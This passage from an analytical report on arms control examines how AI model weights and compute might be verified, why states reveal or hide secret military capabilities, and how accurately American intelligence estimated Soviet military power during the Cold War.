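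| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Deals may need intrusive inspections, which states can often tolerate. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The "dead zone". |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only arms control agreement to come out of the dead zone, and it has no verification system. The superpowers' three attempts to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 show why such agreements are rare. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create an unacceptable risk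 to American secrets.

It is also hard to tell whether a nuclear reactor is part of a weapons programme, yet many states have admitted inspectors to their reactors. Even complete access to a power station reveals very little about the rest of a state's military. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear technology, but it raised no fears about the rest of its defences.

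Vaynman and Volpe scored only five episodes, and they did the scoring themselves for their own theory. Poor relations between the superpowers may also have contributed to the failure of the anti-satellite talks. But the superpowers signed SALT II, which covered long-range missiles, in June 1979, while the satellite talks were making little progress, so politics alone is unlikely to explain the failure.

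### Where AI falls on the grid

AI is not among the 24 technologies, because Vaynman and Volpe counted only weapons and the platforms that carry them. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and suggest that states try to regulate how rivals use AI instead of what AI they possess. But a state's AI strength depends on several things, and some are easier to inspect than others.

Model weights belong in the dead zone. The file looks much the same whether the model recognises tanks or seedlings, so an inspector would have to run the model or study it closely to learn its purpose. Conversion is also fast and may take no longer than loading a new file. Large general-purpose models are also highly integrated, since the same weights can serve companies, intelligence analysts and military planners.

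Model weights are harder to inspect than their place on Vaynman and Volpe's grid suggests. A small model that only recognises armoured vehicles has few uses, which would seem to put it beside nuclear technology, where states tolerate intrusive inspections. But their measure of integration concerns secrets about other things, and the main secret here is the model itself. Anyone who can test it freely can find out which camouflage defeats it, and anyone who copies it has the capability.

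The military software around a model is slightly easier to distinguish from civilian software. Code that arms a warhead has few civilian uses, but an inspector has to read it to find it. This software is also highly integrated, because many weapons can share a guidance module, and a flaw found in one may exist in all of them. Most military software therefore falls in the dead zone too, along with cyber weapons. Mittelsteadt proposes opening only the subsystem that releases a weapon, in an attempt to limit inspection to software with a single use.

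Large computing clusters are harder to classify because they are easy to see, but it is hard to tell what they are used for. A treaty that banned only training AI for military use would put clusters in the dead zone. If the treaty instead capped every large training run, whatever its purpose, inspectors would no longer need to separate military from civilian work, and clusters would be more like warships, which are visible and widely used.

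Under a cap on all large training runs, states would give up some civilian benefits to make a military limit verifiable. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could similarly have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, military and civilian, which would have been much easier to check. But they would also have lost the use of cars, lorries and tractors.

### Better monitoring and better spying

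Sensors and automated analysis can replace people walking around a base, but they may not overcome states' objections to inspections. SIPRI's *The technology of verification* says that verification and military intelligence use exactly the same instruments and techniques. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that technologies that improve monitoring therefore don't always make arms control easier.

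In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this to AI by imagining a treaty under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. To check a run, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers for a war and which sites do national security work.

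Even brief reports on chip use may also reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combines a series of them with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems could infer from data that its rival has stored. If it responds by handing over less, the rival becomes less sure that it is complying and asks for more, so better analysis can make agreement harder.

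Daley's argument is strongest for cooperative monitoring, where the inspected state can withhold the data. Better satellite monitoring made SALT I possible, but this doesn't contradict the argument, because satellites needed nobody's permission and neither side could respond to better cameras by cutting off the pictures. The argument concerns a hypothetical treaty, and nobody has measured how much a real series of chip reports would reveal.

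### How much verification is enough?

No inspection system catches everything, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to Time's *world test ban chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections in August 1960 and the Soviet Union proposed three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew even that offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

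The Americans gradually asked for fewer inspections. Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that Washington had come down from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten, and that he had hoped the Soviets would move up from their figure of two or three in return. By February 1963 the American figure was seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve" (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

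The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on whether to allow three or seven on-site inspections a year. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for on-site inspections. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about acceptable risk rather than seismologists' figures. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's own administration disagreed about how many inspections were necessary.

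The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied the history of the test-ban talks in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). She found that governments agree on verification when the key players want a treaty and believe that workable checks won't cost too much, and that players who don't want a treaty use the technical difficulties to block it.

One difficulty in verifying a nuclear test ban was that a state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but nobody knew exactly how well it would work, because that depended on the geology and on how well the cheat could build and seal the cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and the consequences of getting caught.

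Coe and Vaynman reply that these quarrels matter only because inspections are dangerous. If inspections were harmless, a government could satisfy its most suspicious officials by demanding as many as they liked. This is a good answer to sceptics who would accept a ban if they could trust it, but it doesn't explain the Reagan administration, which said a comprehensive test ban was not a priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily. Domestic politics can also help arms control. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements possible, sometimes with intensive verification.

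Whether verification is adequate also depends on the treaty's purpose. The New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* considers a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. If China already had 200 to 300 warheads, secretly making enough material for another 30 would not entirely upset the balance with its rivals. For a country with no nuclear weapons, even enough material for one or two bombs would matter a great deal. The same inspection system could therefore be adequate for monitoring China but not for monitoring a country without nuclear weapons.

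Negotiators of a limit on AI training would likewise have to decide how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, and how to count a run split between several sites. They would also have to revise the limit as developers learned to get more from the same computing power. Daley expects opponents of a treaty to present every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it. He describes a feedback loop in which governments would then demand more intrusive inspections, which would make the inspected state more afraid of spying and more inclined to restrict access.

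### Can states keep the secrets somewhere else?

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that inspectors should learn whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and that the state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Cryptography may help, but Daley admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile government. No treaty can control what that government's spies infer from other sources.

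A simpler remedy is to keep secrets out of the sites that inspectors visit. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) discuss a treaty against building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at almost everything. They argue that building it would require the very largest data centers, which would stand out from most civilian AI work. States could protect most of their secrets fairly easily, for example by housing training clusters separately from the computers that run military AI.

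This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory that much of the danger of inspections comes from unrelated secrets kept at the same site. But Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They also concede that even their narrower treaty would be harder to verify if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power. Separation may also be expensive if the largest clusters serve companies, intelligence agencies and armed forces at once, as Daley thinks they may.

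Katzke and Futerman add that states would tolerate losing some secrets because so much is at stake with superintelligence. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, a larger benefit from the deal, S, lowers the required chance of detection, but a decisive weapon also increases W−V, the gain from getting it by cheating. If S and W−V both double in the example with λ at 0.1, the required chance of detection rises only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.41.

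Separating sites helps inspectors verify compliance but not assess a rival's strength, because the rival would keep the models, tests and battlefield data that would show its strength at sites they can't inspect.

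## When does a state gain by revealing a secret capability?

A state can show its strength without admitting inspectors by testing a weapon in public, parading it or describing it in a speech, which lets the state control what its rivals see. Most weapons, such as tanks, still work after an enemy has heard of them, so revealing them is fairly safe, but a clandestine capability may stop working once rivals know about it. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that revealing one can still be worthwhile, because the state may gain more political influence in peacetime than it loses in wartime effectiveness.

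A rival may not believe a state that only announces a secret capability. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with a scene from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general hears of a secret Soviet doomsday machine and calls it a trick. The state may therefore have to demonstrate the capability and risk losing it.

### Two conditions

Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability if it has other ways to do the same job and its rival would struggle to respond. They expect it to hide one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter.

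According to East German intelligence sources, CANOPY WING was an American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s designed to disrupt Soviet military communications, including control of nuclear forces. The United States kept it secret because the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. But in 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. This revealed that the Americans were listening, but they had other ways to do so. New procedures and encryption would also have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

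The theory gives less guidance when a capability is irreplaceable but hard to counter, or replaceable but easy to counter. The decision then depends on how long the state thinks a fix would take.

What a state gains by revealing a capability also depends on timing, as Long explained in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. Long sees more value in revealing capabilities in peacetime, when doing so can influence what a rival builds over many years.

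### Hunting Soviet submarines

In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Long says the Americans valued this partly because it could warn them that Moscow was preparing for a major war, and they had few other sources of such warning. They also thought the Soviets could easily counter the tracking if they learned of it, for example by making their submarines quieter. Both conditions favoured secrecy, and the United States guarded the capability closely.

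John Walker, a US Navy sailor who spied for Moscow, revealed that the United States could find Soviet submarines. The Soviets then radically changed their submarine programme, building missiles with much longer ranges so that submarines could stay near home, protected by other Soviet forces, instead of approaching the American coast. The United States needed years to recover some of its ability to find them.

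In the 1980s American admirals began speaking much more openly about this recovered ability, including in testimony to Congress. By then the admirals believed that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew why they needed them. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American industrial strength and convince them that they could not match it.

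Long judges this fairly effective, but the effect of the speeches is hard to separate from that of the submarines themselves. Moscow also had earlier warning of American intentions. According to the Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986), any reasonable analyst could have inferred from official statements since 1970 that Soviet missile submarines were targets. The Americans may also have been too confident that the Soviets could not respond. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The contest for undersea supremacy*, published while the Walker case was in the news, the head of the US Navy said the Soviets were narrowing a gap that had been significant ten years earlier.

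### Making a rival spend money

A state may also reveal a weapon so that its rival will waste money on defences. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2020) gives several American examples from public documents, though he does not vouch for the documents' accuracy.

The United States openly developed the B-1 bomber, which was meant to get past Soviet radar by flying very low. The Soviet Union already spent about 15% of its military budget on air defence, so American strategists expected it to spend more on radars, interceptors and missiles that could counter low-flying aircraft. The Carter administration cancelled the B-1 in 1977, but the Reagan administration revived it and bought 100.

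American officials were more selective about stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. In August 1980 the defense secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States was developing stealth technology. The F-117 attack aircraft entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until 10 November 1988. It put the larger B-2 bomber on display 12 days later, before its first flight. Secrecy had added perhaps 10–15% to the B-2's cost. The defense secretary in 1986 had also kept the F-117 out of that year's raid on Libya because he did not want to reveal that it existed.

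The Americans had unusually good evidence about how quickly the Soviets could respond. Adolf Tolkachev, a senior engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the US. In 1985 US intelligence judged that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. A state considering whether to reveal military AI would need a similar estimate of how quickly its rival could adapt, which is hard to make when the rival's AI is secret too.

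The United States also tried to show what stealth could do while hiding how it worked. Green and Long describe an alleged campaign to feed Soviet intelligence misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence that the Soviets had a system for countering stealth.

Soviet spending on air defence grew by 8% a year after the F-117 entered service. That fits Mahnken's argument, but the Soviets had spent heavily on air defence for decades and might have spent much of the money anyway. Domestic politics also affected the timing of the disclosures. Brown spoke during an election campaign, partly to answer criticism of the decision to cancel the B-1, and the Reagan administration waited until just after the 1988 election to reveal the F-117.

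The United States planned to fake a success in the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four tests in 1983 and 1984 in which an interceptor tried to hit a missile warhead in flight. If the interceptor came close but missed, the test directors planned to blow up the target so that the Soviets would think it had been hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. Before the fourth test, the directors removed the explosives but made the target easier for the interceptor's infrared sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it.

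The Pentagon dropped the deception, partly because America's reputation for technical superiority would have suffered if the Soviets had discovered the bluff. Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, but the wider programme and President Reagan's statements probably influenced them too.

### Could the rival copy it?

A rival that learns about a weapon may build its own. David Allison and Stephen Herzog pressed Green and Long on this danger in an exchange published as *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). The danger is distinct from the risk of countermeasures, because a state might reveal a weapon that nobody can defend against and still end up worse off once its rival has one too.

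Mahnken's cases suggest that copying is a danger but can be slow. The B-1 influenced the design of a Soviet bomber, the Tu-160. But although the Soviets could read about American stealth research in *Aviation Week* from 1975, the CIA thought in 1984 that any Soviet stealth programme was probably at a very early stage. Soviet engineers still had to work out how to make a radar-evading aircraft, even once they knew it was possible.

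A state can limit copying by revealing only what a weapon does. Holmes (2020) recommends this approach in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work. For example, a navy could show that it can hit ships from a certain distance while hiding how the missile and its sensors work. This approach would protect AI capabilities less if rivals are held back mainly by not knowing that something can be done. A rival with enough chips and skilled researchers might be able to copy a capability just from learning that it exists.

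### What makes a display believable?

A display is informative only if a weaker state would find it too hard or too expensive to stage. Suppose that being thought strong is worth 10 to any state. A strong state spends 3 on a display and loses another 4 because its rival learns something useful in war, so it still gains 3 overall. If a weak state would have to spend 12 on a convincing fake, it won't stage one, and the rival can believe what it sees. If it would have to spend only 5, weak states will stage displays too, and the rival won't be able to tell from a display whether a state is strong.

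Only the strong state loses 4 by revealing its capability, because a weak state has no real secret to give away. This makes clandestine capabilities especially awkward to reveal. If secrecy were worth 8 instead of 4, the strong state would lose overall by revealing its capability, even though a weak state could not fake it.

The appearance of military strength is often easy to fake. In 1955 the Soviet air force made its few Bison bombers look like a much larger fleet when they flew over a parade. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships looked more powerful than American ones because they carried their missiles and guns on deck. The better American missiles were out of sight inside the hull.

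Displays are harder to fake when the rival can check them against something it already knows. The Soviets could compare the intercepted conversations of 1983 with what their own pilots had said. Displays are also harder to fake when the rival controls the conditions, as the Union commander did when he inspected the Confederate army at Munfordville. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the United States wanted to impress the Soviets and also prepared the target. Even an honest display shows only the minimum a state can do, since the state may be holding back something better.

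### Exploits, planning and drones

An exploit is a way of using a flaw in a rival's software to break into it or make it fail. Long gives exploits as an example of a capability that a rival can counter with a few lines of code. Demonstrating an exploit is very convincing because the rival can check for the flaw in its own system, but the rival can then fix it. A state with only one good exploit should therefore keep it secret.

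A state whose AI finds new exploits every week is in a better position because it could give up one to show that it can find others. This fits Mahnken's argument that states can reveal more if they can quickly take the next step in a competition. But a single exploit would not prove that the state has a steady supply, since a weaker state might have found one by luck or bought it. Several exploits in different systems would be better evidence, though the state would give up another secret with each one.

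A general skill such as fast planning is easier to show. Suppose an AI system can work out how to supply an army after an enemy destroys half its bridges. A rival could not remove that ability with a single patch. To test it, the rival could invent a country, choose which bridges to destroy and allow ten minutes for an answer. Human planners secretly standing in for the system would struggle to produce a good plan in that time, and the state would not have to reveal its real war plans. However, a rival that saw many answers might learn to predict the system's plans or find situations it handles badly. The rival might also start building a similar system.

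Mass production of drones is the easiest of the three capabilities to reveal without making it less useful. A rival that learns that a country can make 100,000 drones a month still has to find a way to stop them, which may take years and a lot of money. A weaker state could easily stage a single parade, but it would struggle to stage repeated deliveries and visits to working factories. The main danger of these visits is that a rival will learn which factories to bomb.

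A rival that understands the guidance software inside the drones can defeat it more easily, so a state can advertise the number of its drones and hide the model that guides them. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, took a similar approach when he promised to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" with "a number of classified capabilities" (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger*, 2026). China would need to see the drones, or good evidence of their production, to know how seriously to take his promise.

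Hiding a weapon can also make it less useful in war. In the 1860s, the French army developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that it had little chance to work out how to use the gun. The mitrailleuse made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War. An army that hides its AI from most of its own officers could have the same trouble.

### Showing restraint

A state that proves its strength is growing may provoke a preventive war unless it can also show that it won't abuse that strength. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study this problem for a state that may gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, by which they mean the ability to get its way in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a rival might fear it anyway.

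In the model, A is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival, B, doesn't know which. A sends a signal of restraint, and B then decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. Suppose that each side loses 10 in an early war, that B loses 40 if A dominates it, and that dominating B is worth 50 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

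A might try to prove its good intentions by spending money that it can never recover. This works poorly because an aggressive state will pay any amount that a restrained one would. A restrained A would spend up to 10 to avoid a war, but an aggressive A would spend up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate B.

A penalty that A suffers only if it breaks its promise is more useful. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive A has no reason to dominate B, so B doesn't need to know which kind of state it faces. Political scientists call this tying hands. The usual penalty is damage to a government's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state might no longer care what other countries think.

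Another proposal is to keep many of state A's AI chips in a country that could destroy them if A broke its word. A could meanwhile use the chips remotely. But the threat would deter A only if losing the chips outweighed the gains from domination, and a state made rich by AI might regard losing even a large stock of chips as minor.

Leaders and their aims can also change. Suppose no available penalty would stop an aggressive A, and B believes A is restrained now but has a probability *p* of becoming aggressive by the time A gains the advantage. B expects to lose 40 × *p* by waiting and 10 by attacking, so it will wait only if *p* is at most 0.25.

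B can tolerate more doubt about A's intentions if it is unsure that A will gain the advantage. If B thinks there is only a 40% chance that A will ever gain it, B will wait as long as *p* is at most 0.625. A demonstration that convinced B the advantage was certain would bring the limit back down to 0.25. Revealing a capability could therefore deter a rival from starting a war for gain but also give it a reason to start one out of fear.

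Even attempts at reassurance can have this effect. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could give Congress more oversight of secret weapons developed with AI, but they warn that rivals might take the new rules as a sign that such weapons were on the way.

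## How accurately did the West measure Soviet military power?

For four decades, American intelligence agencies estimated Soviet military strength, mostly through unilateral monitoring. The CIA has since declassified many of their estimates, so historians can compare them with what the Soviets had. The agencies became good at counting weapons already in the field, but they were much worse at predicting how many the Soviets would build and at judging what the weapons cost and why Soviet leaders wanted them.

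### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955, a flypast at Moscow's Aviation Day made a few Soviet Bison bombers look like a large fleet. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) describes such displays as "deterrence on the cheap". The flypast fed American fears of a "bomber gap", a Soviet lead in heavy bombers that could reach American cities.

In March 1956, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* estimated that the Soviets had about 40 Bison and 35 Bear heavy bombers in service. It forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. It called the evidence that Bears had reached operational units "tenuous" and said there was too little intelligence to judge the planned size of the bomber force with confidence. The CIA instead reasoned that Soviet leaders would want to destroy American nuclear forces and would have to rely on aircraft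 to do it, so they would build many bombers.

That July, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine long-range bomber bases. According to the web page *Metz, France*, the US Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons, but the photographs showed none at any of the nine bases. The Bisons could have been elsewhere, but a CIA study of aircraft factories also pointed to a small force, and by 1958 the scare was over. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 that it used as tankers.

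By then Americans were worrying about missiles. The Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June, according to an internal history in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by Bird and Bird. But the Soviets had only four ICBM launchers in mid-1961.

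| Date of forecast | Subject | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | Heavy bombers, mid-1959 | 700 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| December 1957 | ICBMs, mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| February 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| February 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 |
| February 1960 | Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers, peak | 250 | 709 |
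| October 1964 | ICBM launchers, mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |

In 1960 analysts from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected ICBM launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a large missile force would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found any trace of such a workforce. The Air Force replied that the agencies had missed critical evidence. U-2s had not photographed large parts of the country, so the missiles might be there. As Bird and Bird point out, the agencies had to prove that the missiles were not there, and only pictures of every likely site could do that.

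The armed services also had money at stake. A large Soviet threat would justify the Air Force's bombers and missiles, and in an August 1960 estimate the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, predicted 200. The CIA predicted 400. Even the lowest prediction was more than twice the actual number.

The same month, an American satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September estimate that ended the argument. The estimate was 10–25 Soviet launchers, down from 50–100 in June. Analysts now had good coverage of more than half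 the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They concluded that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely and that Moscow was waiting for a better one. The Air Force still thought there were about 50 launchers.

By then the United States had reacted to the supposed gap by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after the Soviet successes of 1957. By 1961 at the latest, it had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union. Garthoff says American estimators preferred to err on the high side because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money. They rarely considered that the weapons America built in response might lead the Soviets to build more.

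### Good counts and bad forecasts

Satellites soon let analysts count missiles reliably. An October 1963 estimate published by the State Department listed 18 ICBM complexes and 105–120 working launchers. Because launch sites took so long to build, analysts could also forecast launcher numbers a year or two ahead. But satellites could not show what was happening inside buildings, which let the Soviets hide biological weapons plants.

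Forecasts further into the future were now too low. Estimators assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with a few hundred ICBMs, because that was enough to deter an attack. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, since the United States also mainly wanted deterrence and was building more than 1,000. Even the Air Force forecast only 600–900 Soviet ICBMs for 1970.

The agencies underestimated shorter-range missiles for a similar reason. American planners cared most about weapons that could reach the United States, and regarded Europe and Asia as peripheral. Soviet planners gave high priority to missiles that could hit the American nuclear forces near their borders. In both cases, where evidence was missing, the analysts assumed that the Soviet military needed what an American one would.

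An accurate count of army units could also mislead analysts about the army's size. The estimate of about 175 Soviet divisions was probably sound, but analysts had assumed that the average division had 70% of its full complement of soldiers. Most had far fewer, and the average was about half the assumed level. The divisions in East Germany, which Western observers could watch closely, were unusually well manned.

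American analysts discovered that they had overestimated the size of the Soviet armed forces after Khrushchev announced in January 1960 that they had about 3.6 million members. The American estimate at the time was 4.3 million. The CIA asked the military services to justify their numbers, and in many cases they couldn't. In a new estimate that May, analysts concluded that Khrushchev was "substantially correct". His claim about missiles, which American analysts had accepted, was false.

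### How the CIA priced Soviet forces

Even a perfect count leaves an analyst with thousands of unlike things. The CIA used money as a common measure because it had no other way to add up missiles, planes and men. Prices also seemed to capture quality, since better weapons usually cost more. Moscow published a single figure for defence spending, which the CIA considered patently false, so the agency built its own total in what analysts called the building-block method:

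1. List the Soviet forces and everything that supports them. By 1983 the list had more than 1,000 components, according to *Russian Military Budget Expenditures*.
2. Estimate how much equipment the Soviets bought for each component that year, how many people served in it and what it took to keep it running.
3. Price each item twice: in dollars, at what it would cost in the United States, and in rubles, at what it cost the Soviet Union.
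4. Add up each set of prices.

Research and development did not fit the method, because it left too little to count, and the CIA estimated it separately.

The dollar total was meant to compare the size of the two countries' military efforts, and the ruble total to show how heavily defence weighed on the Soviet economy. No single exchange rate converted one to the other. In *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (Helms, 1967), the CIA director valued that year's spending on Moscow's missile defences at 100 million rubles, or $165 million, and spending on missile submarines at 140 million rubles, or $340 million. A ruble therefore bought $1.65 worth of missile defences but about $2.40 worth of missile submarines.

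The difference was greatest for personnel. In an invented example, Country A has 1 million professional soldiers, each paid $20,000 a year, and buys 5,000 tanks at $1 million each, so it spends $25 billion. Country B has 3 million conscripts, each paid 1,000 rubles a year, and buys 5,000 tanks at 1 million rubles each, so it spends 8 billion rubles.

At A's prices, B's army costs $65 billion, 2.6 times as much as A's, and $60 billion of that is for conscripts. At B's prices, B's army costs only a third more than A's, which would cost 6 billion rubles. B has so many soldiers partly because they cost it so little, but the dollar total values each of them at a professional's wage. If A gives its soldiers a 10% pay rise, B's army appears to grow by $6 billion although nothing in B has changed.

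The dollar figures were nevertheless prominent in American debates about defence. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* valued Soviet military activities in 1976 at about $120 billion, roughly a third more than American spending. The agency's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* addresses a common question about such figures. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one and supported military programmes at least as large, how could the two countries spend similar shares of their output on defence? Part of the answer is that analysts compared the programmes in dollars but calculated the Soviet share of output in rubles, and soldiers were much cheaper at ruble prices.

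### The revisions of 1976 and 1983

In May 1976 the CIA announced that Soviet defence took 11–13% of the country's gross national product (GNP), up from its previous estimate of less than 8%. It raised its estimate of 1975 spending from 34 billion rubles to 55–60 billion. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, says that about 90% of the increase came from new information about ruble prices and costs, and very little from discovering more weapons. Noren also co-wrote the main history of these estimates, Firth and Noren's *Soviet defense spending* (1998).

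Some officials had already suspected an error. A 1975 Defense Department paper argued that the true share was much more likely to be 10–20% than the 6–8% in CIA studies. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* later applied the higher share to the whole 1970–1976 period.

When the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending, it did not change its view of how strong the Soviet forces were. The same tanks and missiles had cost more to make than the agency had believed, which meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought. Anyone who used spending to measure strength would have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had become far more dangerous.

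The next large correction went the other way. For years the CIA had reported that Soviet defence spending was rising by 4–5% a year. In 1983 it announced that spending on new weapons had been flat since 1976 and that total spending had grown much more slowly than it had thought. (The Soviets were still adding new weapons every year, but no longer spending more on them each year.)

The analysts had missed the change partly because they inferred future spending from the weapons the Soviets were developing. In 1981, a study that drew on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to keep rising to pay for all those weapons. Noren recalls that the 1983 finding met a great deal of resistance among senior CIA officials and in the Defense Department. It arrived during President Reagan's military build-up, which a rapidly growing Soviet threat had helped justify. A draft paper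 arguing that Moscow had planned the slowdown never came out.

Outside critics disagreed about whether the CIA underestimated or overestimated Soviet military spending. Steven Rosefielde's *False Science* accused it of underestimating the Soviet build-up. Some critics put the true budget at twice the CIA's figure for 1970 and perhaps three times its figure for 1979. The economist Franklyn Holzman argued that the CIA overstated Soviet spending, particularly when it compared the two countries in dollars. The 1976 revision supported the charge of underestimation on ruble costs, and the 1983 revision supported the charge of overestimation on growth.

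### Team B

The most famous challenge to the estimates concerned what the Soviets intended to do with their weapons. In 1976 some members of a presidential advisory board thought the estimates understated the Soviet threat. George Bush, then head of the CIA, let a group of hawkish outside experts, known as Team B, see the same secret evidence and write a rival assessment.

*From the Archives* (2025), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reprints part of Team B's report. Team B argued that Soviet leaders saw no conflict between deterring a nuclear war and preparing to win one. It called the official view, which treated the two as alternatives, "a grave and dangerous flaw". The complaint had some basis, since the estimators had assumed for years that Moscow would settle for a modest deterrent and had been badly wrong about the number of Soviet missiles.

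But Team B's own predictions were poor. It expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It expected a mobile missile defence system, which never appeared. It found no sign that the Soviets had a way to detect submarines without sound, and treated the lack of evidence as ominous. The Air Force had reasoned in much the same way about missing missile sites in 1960. Team B also described a relentless build-up that the civilian economy did nothing to restrain, when Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending.

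Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He worked on some of the earlier estimates, so he is not a neutral judge, but the errors about bombers and missile defences don't depend on his opinion. Soviet intentions are harder to settle. Air Force intelligence maintained for about 30 years that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, while the CIA mostly thought it wanted deterrence and whatever advantage it could get, and both could cite the same missiles as evidence. Garthoff says no evidence has emerged that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win a nuclear war, but he doesn't think the debate can be fully resolved.

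### What the Soviet collapse did and didn't settle

By 1989 published figures for the share of Soviet GNP spent on defence differed by a factor of eight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reported that the Soviet defence minister put the share at 3% and Mikhail Gorbachev at 9%. American intelligence put it at 15–17%, and the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish American group, at 23–25%. The figures differed partly because they covered different spending. The Committee included most military research and pensions, which it said other estimates left out.

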